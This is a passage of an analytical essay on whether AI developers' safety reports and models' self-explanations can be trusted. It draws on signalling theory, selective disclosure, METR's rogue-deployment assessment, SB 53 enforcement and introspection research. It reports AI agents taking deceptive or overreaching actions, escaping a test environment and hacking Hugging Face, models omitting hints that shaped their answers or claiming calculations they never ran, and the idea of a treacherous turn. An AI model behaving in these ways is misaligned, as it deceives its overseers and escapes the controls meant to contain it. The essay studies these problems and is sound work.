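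Someone who believes the report has more reason to worry about what Claude does with an open internet connection, but also somewhat more reason to believe Anthropic the next time it reports a problem.

### Telling the truth to prepare a lie

A source may tell the truth now in order to be believed when it lies later. The economist Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis of this strategy in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a listener doesn't know whether a source is a friend, who shares the listener's aims, or an enemy, who has opposite ones. In each round the source learns a fact and makes a statement about it. The listener acts on the statement and then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter much more than others.

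An enemy who lies in an unimportant round gains little and permanently loses the listener's confidence. The enemy therefore does better to tell the truth while the stakes are low, build up a reputation, and lie once the gain outweighs the value of all the influence it will lose. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the usual pattern in such models as a period of trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. Their own model is of a spy who holds back secret information to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

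A record of true statements can still raise a source's credibility, but only to the extent that an enemy might have lied instead. Suppose that the source is a friend with probability 0.3, and that a friend always tells the truth. If an enemy would certainly tell the truth in the first round, a true statement leaves that probability unchanged. If an enemy would lie half of the time, one true statement raises it to 0.46, and five in a row raise it to 0.93. A good record is weaker evidence when enemies are more patient, because a patient enemy will tell the truth early in order to be believed later.

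Readers of system cards can therefore judge a developer's past reports by how much it could have gained by lying in them. Admitting that a model sent a false tip to a website is unpleasant, but lying about it would not have won Anthropic much business. A developer would have far more to gain by lying if its model were well ahead of its rivals' and it had private evidence that the model was deceiving its testers. A long record of candor about small matters would help readers least in that situation. This is a reason to expect an honest company and a patient dishonest one to have similar records so far, not a reason to think that Anthropic is hostile.

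The same reasoning applies to trust in a model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to get its way. Good behavior in small tasks would then be weak evidence of what the system would do with real power, because a system planning such a turn would also behave well in them.

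Sobel's listener learns the truth after every round, but outsiders may never learn whether a statement about an AI model's activations was true. If they never do, an honest developer can't earn credit for its accuracy, and a dishonest one need not fear exposure. In 1992, Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model to sources whose own information is imperfect. Such a source can pass off its lies as honest mistakes, and may deceive people repeatedly without anyone being certain of it. A developer that relies on an error-prone interpretability tool always has that excuse.

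A developer can also change, whereas the source in Sobel's model is a friend or an enemy from the beginning. The developer may replace its managers, run short of money or face a ruthless new competitor. Its record from before the change then partly reflects different people under different pressures.

In Sobel's model, even an enemy tells the truth as long as future influence is worth more to it than anything it could gain by lying now. Sobel presents this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. Under that condition, readers could rely on a developer without knowing whether it was a friend, provided they could tell when the stakes had become high enough to change its behavior.

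### Agreement among untrusted sources

A reader who can't trust any one source might hope to learn more from several. Suppose that n organizations examine the same model, that each is honest with probability 0.3 independently of the others, and that all of them say "safe". If the model is unsafe, this can happen only if every one of them is dishonest, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ. So

P(safe | all say "safe") = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − r)ⁿ)

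With h = 0.5, the probability that the model is safe is 0.59 for one organization, 0.67 for two and 0.97 for ten. Ten sources can therefore make a claim almost certain even if each is more likely than not to be dishonest.

Agreement does not make the organizations more trustworthy. The probability that any particular one is honest is r times the probability that the model is safe, which is 0.18 with one organization, 0.20 with two and 0.29 with ten, and never exceeds the original 0.3. A reader can therefore become nearly sure that the model is safe without gaining any reason to trust any of the organizations about something else.

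If r is 0, the formula gives h for any number of sources, so a million organizations that are certain to say "safe" would leave the reader at 0.5. If each source has a 1% chance of being honest, belief in the model's safety does rise, but slowly, reaching 0.53 with ten sources and 0.73 with a hundred.

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone gives the story little support, but Lewis thought their agreement could make it highly probable. Laurence BonJour later went further, arguing that the witnesses need no credibility of their own.

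Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005) replied that BonJour's version fails. If each witness is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, and the witnesses are independent, their agreement is also equally likely in both cases, so it is no evidence for the story. This is the case where r = 0. In 2007 Huemer found conditions under which two individually worthless sources can support a claim by agreeing. But those sources are not independent in the sense the earlier proofs require, because their reports are linked in a way that makes agreement more likely when the claim is true.

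Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offer a more encouraging model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Their witnesses are of unknown reliability. A reliable one reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers as if by rolling dice, and makes the report in question with some probability a, whether it is true or not. After a single report,

P(reliable | report) = rh / (rh + a(1 − r))

The dishonest developer who always says "safe" is the special case where a = 1. The report makes its source more credible when a is smaller than h, which can easily happen when a witness could say many different things.

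Suppose two laboratories are looking for the feature that drives some behavior in a model, and there are 20 equally plausible candidates. Each laboratory is reliable with probability 0.3, and an unreliable one picks a candidate at random. If one laboratory names a feature, the probability that this is the right one rises from 0.05 to about 0.34, but the laboratory's credibility stays at 0.3. If the second independently names the same feature, the probability that they are right rises to 0.83, and each laboratory's probability of being reliable rises to 0.74.

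Laboratories that a skeptical reader barely trusts can gain trust by agreeing on an odd technical detail that none of them had a reason to prefer. Two unreliable laboratories would seldom pick the same one of 20 features by chance, although a match is more likely if one feature is the obvious guess. Agreement that a model is safe could not create trust in this way, because two dishonest laboratories that both wanted to reassure people would say the same thing without coordinating.

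Sources with opposed interests are useful for the same reason. A dishonest competitor of the developer would want to call the model unsafe. If such a competitor would say "safe" only 10% of the time, whatever the truth, then one competitor that examines the model and calls it safe raises belief in its safety to 0.84. Raising belief that far would take about five organizations that all wanted to reassure the public.

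### When the sources share a tool or data

The figure of 0.97 for ten organizations depends on their being independent and on honest ones never making mistakes. But interpretability tools do make mistakes. Suppose a tool has a 20% chance of missing the problem in an unsafe model, and that when it does, even an honest organization reports that the model is safe. The figure then depends heavily on whether the organizations use the same tool or separate tools that fail independently.

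| Laboratories saying "safe" | Tools that never fail | Separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Any number, at most | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Ten laboratories using separate tools do almost as well as if their tools were perfect, because so many tools are very unlikely to fail at once. If the laboratories share a tool, a single failure misleads every honest laboratory, so adding laboratories protects only against dishonesty, and adding more than ten hardly helps. Two tools with different names may also share a weakness, for example if their makers trained both on descriptions written by the same language model.

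When a developer runs ten different tools on its own model, the tools protect against one another's mistakes, but the public hears about all ten results from the same company. If the company is dishonest, it will say "safe" whatever the tools show, so belief in the model's safety can't rise above 0.59, the figure for a single source that never makes mistakes.

That ceiling also applies to ten newspapers that repeat the same system card and, less obviously, to ten outside laboratories that examine only the activations a developer has selected for them. Even if every laboratory is honest and has a perfect tool, a dishonest developer could have sent them only harmless activations.

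## What silence and selective reporting reveal

When a developer chooses which activations to send to outside laboratories, people can sometimes learn from what it leaves out. If a job applicant offers references from every employer except the last, the interviewer will wonder what happened there. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that under certain conditions this kind of suspicion pushes nearly everyone to disclose what they know.

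Their argument applies to evidence that a seller can withhold but can't fake, such as a certificate that buyers can confirm with the laboratory that issued it. Buyers must also know that the seller has the evidence. Suppose four AI developers have had their models examined, and the models scored 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100. Customers know the four scores but not which developer's model got which, and every developer wants customers to think as highly of its model as possible.

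1. If all four stay silent, customers expect each model to score 50, the average. The developer with 80 does better by publishing its score.
2. The three silent developers now average 40, so the one with 60 publishes.
3. The remaining two average 30, so the one with 40 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 20 is left, and customers can work out its score whether or not it publishes.

Economists call this unraveling. It requires only that customers notice who is silent and ask why, not that anyone be honest or that a law require disclosure. Disclosure of this kind is no sign of good will, because a selfish developer with a score of 60 would publish it too.

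### When silence has an innocent explanation

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if some sellers have no evidence to publish. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that a seller with bad enough news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

Suppose that the quality of a developer's model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q, the developer has no evidence about the quality and can't prove that it has none. Otherwise it knows the quality and can publish proof. It publishes if the quality is above some threshold t and stays silent if the quality is below t.

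1. Developers without evidence make up a share q of the total, and their average quality is 1/2.
2. Developers hiding bad evidence make up a share (1 − q)t, and their average quality is t/2.
3. Readers therefore expect a silent developer's quality to be

   [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

4. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives

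   (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

5. The positive solution is t = (√q − q)/(1 − q), which simplifies to

   t = √q / (1 + √q)

If half of all developers have no evidence, the threshold is 0.41. Out of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have nothing to publish and about 21 because their evidence is bad. Readers expect a quality of 0.41 from all 71, which is too low for the 50, who average 0.5, and too high for the 21, who average 0.21.

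Silence reveals more when fewer developers lack evidence. If only 1% lack it, the threshold falls to 0.09, and nine out of ten silent developers are withholding evidence they have. If almost all of them lack it, the threshold is close to 0.5 and readers learn almost nothing from silence.

### How well interpretability reports fit the argument

Some of the assumptions hold fairly well for interpretability reports. Publishing finished research takes little extra effort, although a detailed report might give away trade secrets. Readers can also notice when a familiar kind of report is missing. Anthropic has included a section on its model's internals in successive system cards. If it dropped the section, few people would believe that nobody had studied the internals, so q is close to zero for the section as a whole.

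For any particular analysis, q is probably much higher, because hardly anyone outside a company knows which features its researchers searched for. If a card contains nothing about whether the model plans to disable its own monitoring, the researchers may have found that it does, found that it doesn't and thought this not worth reporting, or never checked. Readers can't easily hold a missing result against the company when they don't know whether there was one.

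A bigger problem is that developers can make findings up. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that economic models of voluntary disclosure assume that a firm reveals its information truthfully if it reveals it at all, for example because an auditor would check it. A developer's finding about a private model's activations has no such guarantee, so the developer that scored 20 could claim to have scored 80. If all four claimed 80, customers would go back to expecting 50 from each. The assumption is much closer to true for open-weight models, because outsiders can repeat the measurements.

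The argument also requires everyone to agree on which results are better. A developer might have a fairly innocent reason of another kind for silence: it expected the public to misunderstand a reading, such as the references to deception in the arithmetic example. Silence also does a company no harm with the many people who never open a system card and so don't notice what it left out.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

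An outside evaluator could make silence more informative by announcing in advance which companies were taking part and what it would measure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a more cautious arrangement. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR mainly studied what the agents could and would do, not their activations, but companies could ask for the same terms in an interpretability review.

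Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR prepared a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

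METR says the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without an announcement until it had approved the release of any of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymize that information. METR mentioned this explicitly only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on strong relationships with them. A reader commented beneath the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

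The option to leave silently matters most for the unraveling argument, because it keeps the public from knowing that a company has withheld anything. If five companies had started and one had left after seeing a damaging private report, the public would have read about four companies, just as if only four had started. There is no evidence that this happened. METR now lists Amazon as another company with which it has piloted risk assessments, but it gives no date, so Amazon's absence from the report is not evidence that it withdrew.

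A reader can infer that each of the four companies preferred staying on these terms to leaving. This is some evidence that METR found nothing so damaging that a company would not accept its publication and could not redact it. It is weak evidence that the company's agents are safe, because a company with poor results could also stay fairly comfortably if nobody could tell which results were its own. But anonymity may have made the report more informative about the industry as a whole, because it gave companies with poor results less reason to leave.

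In the report, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Companies trying to look good would not have picked these results, so their right to redact is little reason to doubt the findings.

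Selective reporting is a reason for caution, especially about reassuring findings. For example, METR thinks that monitoring models' written reasoning is likely to work, based partly on its own experiments and partly on companies' statements that they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. Even a reader who trusts METR completely must still rely on the companies for the claim about training.

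METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR described its own compromises in detail, which an evaluator that cared only about seeming independent probably would not have done. This is a reason to believe METR about the redactions.

### Publishing the reassuring results

A developer can mislead people with accurate results if it runs many analyses and publishes only the reassuring ones. Suppose that each analysis of a model gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe, and that the analyses err independently. A reader who is undecided about whether the model is safe sees three reassuring results.

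If the developer ran only those three analyses, the reader should become quite confident:

P(safe) = 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³) = 0.96

Now suppose the developer ran ten analyses and would have published any three that came out well. A safe model would almost certainly produce at least three reassuring results out of ten, but an unsafe model would also do so 62% of the time. The probability that the model is safe is then only 1/(1 + 0.62), or 0.62. If the developer had run thirty analyses, even an unsafe model would almost always have produced three reassuring results, so the probability would stay at about 0.50.

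The unpublished results could completely change the conclusion. If the developer ran ten analyses and the seven it did not publish were worrying, the probability that the model is safe is about 1 in 30,000, but the reader still sees the same three true results.

Selective reporting can happen without any intention to deceive, and it affects the published record in much the same way. A researcher may sincerely decide that an analysis with a worrying result "didn't work", perhaps because the tool often makes mistakes, but accept a reassuring result from the same tool without rechecking it.

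Medical researchers partly remedy this problem by registering drug trials before running them. A developer could similarly give an outside body a dated list of the analyses it planned to run and say what would count as a worrying result. If the list contained three analyses and all three came out well, the reader could be 96% confident that the model was safe. If it contained ten and the developer published three, the reader would know that seven were missing and could ask why. The unraveling argument would then apply to the missing seven, because the developer would presumably have published them if they had been reassuring. The developer could still have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of computing time, but it would have to give one.

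A developer could get around registration by running the analyses in secret first and registering only those that came out well. That would be harder if it had to register them before it finished training the model. Registration also works better for planned tests than for discoveries. Anthropic could not have listed its ten patterns in advance, because they emerged when Claude sorted the transcripts. But it could register a prediction of how often each pattern would appear in new transcripts, then publish the counts whatever they were.

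### When a lie costs more than it earns

Registration does not stop a developer from inventing a result, but the threat of punishment might. Let G be what a developer would gain from a false statement, F what it would lose if it were caught and punished, including fines and lost business, and p the probability of that happening. A lie doesn't pay if

pF > G

If a developer has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter it from lying. Taking away the profit from the lie is not enough unless the developer is certain to be caught. If the penalty is large enough, readers can expect even a selfish developer to say what it believes. Its statements then become more like the unfakeable evidence in the unraveling argument. Readers would still need to know whether the developer's tools were accurate.

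California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of the few laws that specifically address false statements about AI safety. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model evading its developer's control.

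Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a developer might break it by publishing only its reassuring results. But many interpretability findings fall outside the ban because they have little to do with catastrophic risk. One example is Anthropic's statement that a model knew it was making up a test run of a browser game. The ban would be more likely to cover a statement that researchers had found no sign of a model planning to escape control.

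The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Honest developers with imperfect tools might otherwise publish nothing for fear of being wrong. But the exemption also allows a dishonest developer to blame the tool for a false statement, although the developer would have to persuade a court that relying on the tool was reasonable.

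The penalties are small. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, and lets only the state's Attorney General sue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Even the smallest company that could face the penalty takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a company had a one in five chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $200,000 to it, unless the state counted several violations or the company feared other losses more.

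Other parts of the law make silence more informative and lies easier to catch. Large developers must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments required by their frameworks, including the results. If they redact anything from a required document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are stricter than the terms METR agreed to. But developers write their own frameworks, and a company that has to publish its findings may prefer to assess risks less thoroughly.

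*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to choose and disclose suitable safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53's ban on false statements. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own commitments can benefit from vague wording, which makes it harder to show that a statement about keeping them was false.

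The law was also little help in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, although Hugging Face already knew about it. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

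States have relied more on older, broader laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings and concealing the risks of ChatGPT, according to Fortune. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) warned the company that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

California filed its own lawsuit on November 16. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI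 change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of a silence much like the one in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, investigators know the evidence exists and have some reason to suspect it is unflattering. But this account comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and a company facing a lawsuit may also withhold harmless documents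 on its lawyers' advice.

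## Whether a model's account of itself can be checked

People who get too little information from a company can also question its model. Suppose a chatbot picks option C in a chemistry question because the user happened to mention that a professor had chosen C. The user asks why, and the chatbot replies with a paragraph of chemistry that leaves out the professor. This false explanation could have come about in three ways:

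- The model has no access to the process. Whatever linked the professor's choice to the answer has no effect on what the model writes about itself, so it writes something plausible.
- The model has access, but its training taught it to write something else. Graders liked explanations with chemistry in them, so it produces chemistry.
- The model misleads the user on purpose. It leaves out the professor because the user would otherwise trust the answer less.

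A model may explain its answer incorrectly because it has no access to the internal state that produced the answer, because training gave it a habit of explaining itself that way, or because it is being deliberately deceptive. The explanation could be word for word the same in all three cases, so reading it more carefully won't help. Researchers have to change something and see whether the explanation changes too. If the model has no access, the explanation will stay the same when they alter the internal state, however they phrase the question. If training is the cause, weakening the trained habit should bring out the true explanation. Deliberate deception takes more evidence to establish. Researchers would need to find that the model represented both the true explanation and the advantage of hiding it, and that it stopped hiding it when there was nothing to gain, whereas a trained habit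 would probably continue.

A model that misdescribes its own arithmetic because it has no access to it may be honest about everything else, but one that deceives on purpose gives people a reason to doubt whatever it tells them.

### How models add

Researchers don't fully understand how language models add, but what they have found doesn't look much like the method taught in schools. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), models often represent a number by the remainders it leaves when divided by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they seem to rely on a collection of rough rules instead of one general procedure. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that adds 6 and 8 by working out several remainders in parallel. The sum leaves 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. The numbers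 4 and 24 leave the same remainders as 14, so the model needs the remainder for at least one larger divisor to identify the answer.

A model's explanation of how it adds may leave out the method it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it.

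Anthropic says Claude seems unaware of its own method, which would mean it lacks access to that method. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because a model that could report its parallel paths might still give the schoolbook method if training had rewarded that answer. Deception seems unlikely, since the model had nothing obvious to gain from it.

A model that writes out its working, by contrast, can use what it has written. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model whose developer published versions from successive stages of training. The model added numbers of two, four and six digits. Dalton could read from the activations whether a column had received a carry, but altering the activations to flip the carry seldom changed the answer as arithmetic predicts. One method produced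 the predicted answer in 1 of 64 test cases for the earliest version and 8 of 64 for the finished one. Another method never produced it in 64 cases.

Dalton stopped the model from attending to particular steps in its written working and measured how much this changed what came next. Blocking a statement about a carry had more effect in the later versions than in the earliest. Dalton also gave each version working written by another, and all three did best with working from the finished version.

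So the model used part of its written explanation to calculate the answer. The carry could also be read from the model's internal state, but the model may not have been using it there, although Dalton allows that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places. A report that the model "represents the carry" would have been true, but it would have misled anyone who took it to explain the answer. Written working that influences the answer isn't necessarily good working, either. The middle version was about as sensitive to written carries as the finished one, but its working didn't improve its accuracy as much.

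### Admitting to a hint

The example of the professor resembles a standard test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, take the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

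Chen and colleagues tested two earlier models in this way in 2025. Young gives the rates from that test as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The best of the newer models do far better, but the worst is about level with DeepSeek-R1, so a user can't assume that a recent model will disclose what influenced its answer.

Every model could see the hint, so ignorance of it can't explain why a model left it out, though the model might have had no access to the hint's effect on its answer. Models were least likely to mention hints that played on their tendency to stay consistent (35.5%) or to please the user (53.9%). If they were hiding whatever looked bad, they should instead have mentioned hints that involved unethical information or exploiting the grader least often. This is only weak evidence against deliberate concealment as the main cause, because training might also have taught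 models to flag unethical hints.

Looking inside a model can also help check its account of itself. When Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint and made up steps that led to it. The claim to have run a calculation doesn't fit well under any of the three failures. There was apparently no calculation for Claude to lack access to, and Anthropic compares the behavior to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is indifference to the truth rather than an attempt to hide it.

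Anyone who can edit a question and read the model's reasoning can run a hint test, which is an advantage over most interpretability research. But the test shows only whether a model mentions an influence the tester planted. A model that acknowledges nine out of ten planted hints could still be wrong about everything else that shaped its answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also show users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so if a hint is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out.

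### Planting a thought

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is observing its own states or making up a convincing story. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) addresses this by planting a state whose content the researcher already knows and asking the model whether it notices anything.

The latest work on Claude goes well beyond this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the parts of a model's activations that it can put into words. If h is the activation in some middle layer and h_final is the activation in the last layer, from which the model picks its next word, they calculate

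J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

J is the effect of a small change to h on the last layer, at the same point or later in the text, averaged over a thousand passages. J gives a pattern for each word in the vocabulary, which indicates that the model is ready to output that word if the context calls for it.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strongly active just before the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

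That is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers selected these patterns for their effect on the model's words. In a more informative test, they recorded the activation that a concept produces when someone asks Claude about it, and split it into a part made of these sayable patterns and a remainder. The sayable part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder worked only 5% of the time. This is about the best current evidence for a lack of access, since most of what the model represents about a concept seems to have almost no direct effect on its reports.

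Asking a model a question can also activate patterns that were inactive when it did the original task. When Claude had to predict the next word in a story set in the past, it got the tense right, but its pattern for "past" never became active. That pattern did become active when the researchers asked when the events took place. A model that explains an answer afterward may therefore be drawing on something that the question activated.

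Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the test for planted thoughts, but they wrote the start of Claude's answer, which claimed to have detected one. With nothing planted, Claude was most likely to name an elephant. When they planted "lightning", it named lightning, and it named the planted concept in most trials. Lindsey's test was harder because the models also had to notice that a thought had been planted. Under the best conditions Lindsey found, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the thought and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

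Twenty percent might mean that the models usually can't detect a planted thought, or that they usually don't mention it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that failure to mention it explains much of the shortfall, at least in open models. Gemma3-27B, a Google model, detected 10.8% of planted concepts and never reported one that wasn't there. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only to 7.3%. If the change had only made the model readier to say yes, false alarms should have risen about as much as detection. So the model had access to many of these concepts, but a trained habit kept it from reporting them.

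Training can also produce the ability. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a planted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared when the developer trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. So a model's training can make its reports either informative or wrong.

The results also depend on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a document explaining introspection cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's. Researchers can also verify more easily that a model has noticed a foreign thought than that it has correctly reported its own reasons, because only in the first case do they know the right answer. These experiments show that some self-reports depend on internal states, but not that a model can say why it recommended one drug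 over another.

### Where the words come from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces models' self-reports back to the text the models learned from. The study used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (roughly, word-sized pieces of text) that Pythia learned from. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a later collection of web text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that turned OLMo 2 into an assistant. The people who chose those conversations therefore chose that the model would talk this way.

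The finished model's answers about itself also depended on how Šekrst put the question. It answered no in 23 of 25 tries when asked "Are you conscious?", but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When it was asked to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with details such as jogging through a park.

Šekrst argues from this that where a self-report comes from bears on whether it should count as evidence at all. If someone says it is raining because they can see rain, their words are evidence about the weather. A recording of the same sentence is not, even if it happens to be raining. To be admissible as evidence about a model's internal states, a self-report has to meet three conditions:

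1. It stays the same when the question is reframed without changing what is being asked, even if the new wording assumes the opposite answer.
2. The word "I" in it refers to the system that produced it.
3. Either no stage of training made that form of words the model's standard answer, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state. To demonstrate this, researchers must identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, then change it while keeping the question fixed, and find that the report changes.

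Every model now in use has had training that teaches standard answers, so in practice the last condition requires changing the model, which is the only way to show that a report has support. Counting phrases can show only that a report needs it.

Šekrst's standard leads to the same conclusion as Petruzella's credibility trap, because it excludes trained denials of consciousness as well as trained claims to it. Expressions of uncertainty can also be trained, and Anthropic asks for them on this subject in its published constitution for Claude.

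People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, so learned wording can't by itself disqualify a report. Šekrst replies that human reports meet the last condition by its second route, because they vary regularly with the strength of a stimulus and break down in particular ways after brain damage. But human reports don't always pass. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who confidently explained their own behavior by causes they could not have observed. Like a chatbot's explanations, theirs were about why they did something, not what they were feeling.

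The argument for demanding an intervention seems sound. The measurements behind it cover models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst doesn't claim they settle anything about much larger ones. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's experiments as an example of the required kind of evidence, though an unreliable and narrow one. Šekrst also cites the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues approvingly, which looks a little generous, because Gurnee and colleagues picked out their patterns by the words those patterns make a model say, and the last condition forbids something close to that. The swaps that used activations recorded while Claude was answering a question about the concept come closer to meeting that condition.

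### What a self-explanation has to beat

A stable report that depends on some internal state may still be a poor explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that explain people's decisions, not their own, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. It distinguishes between predicting what someone will choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and identifying what actually produced the choice. Good predictions and convincing rationales are evidence only of the first two, because a system could predict the choice by one method and then make up a rationale for it.

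Wang therefore wants researchers to state exactly what the explanation is supposed to be right about, and then check whether a system that only makes up plausible explanations would pass the same test. For a chatbot, that system could be a second model that sees only the question and the answer. If its explanations are just as convincing and predict the chatbot's other answers just as well, researchers should not credit the chatbot's own explanations to knowledge of its inner workings.

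Even a correct account of what caused an output may not be what a user wants. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that methods for explaining AI outputs provide causes, not reasons. Giving someone's reasons means showing why the decision looked right from their point of view, which presupposes recognizable beliefs and concerns. A statement such as "The word 'professor' raised the probability of C" refers to neither. Graff warns that users who mistake such a statement for a reason may rely on it too much.

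### Training models to report on themselves

The most hopeful answer to these objections is to train a model to report on itself and to check its answers against known facts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

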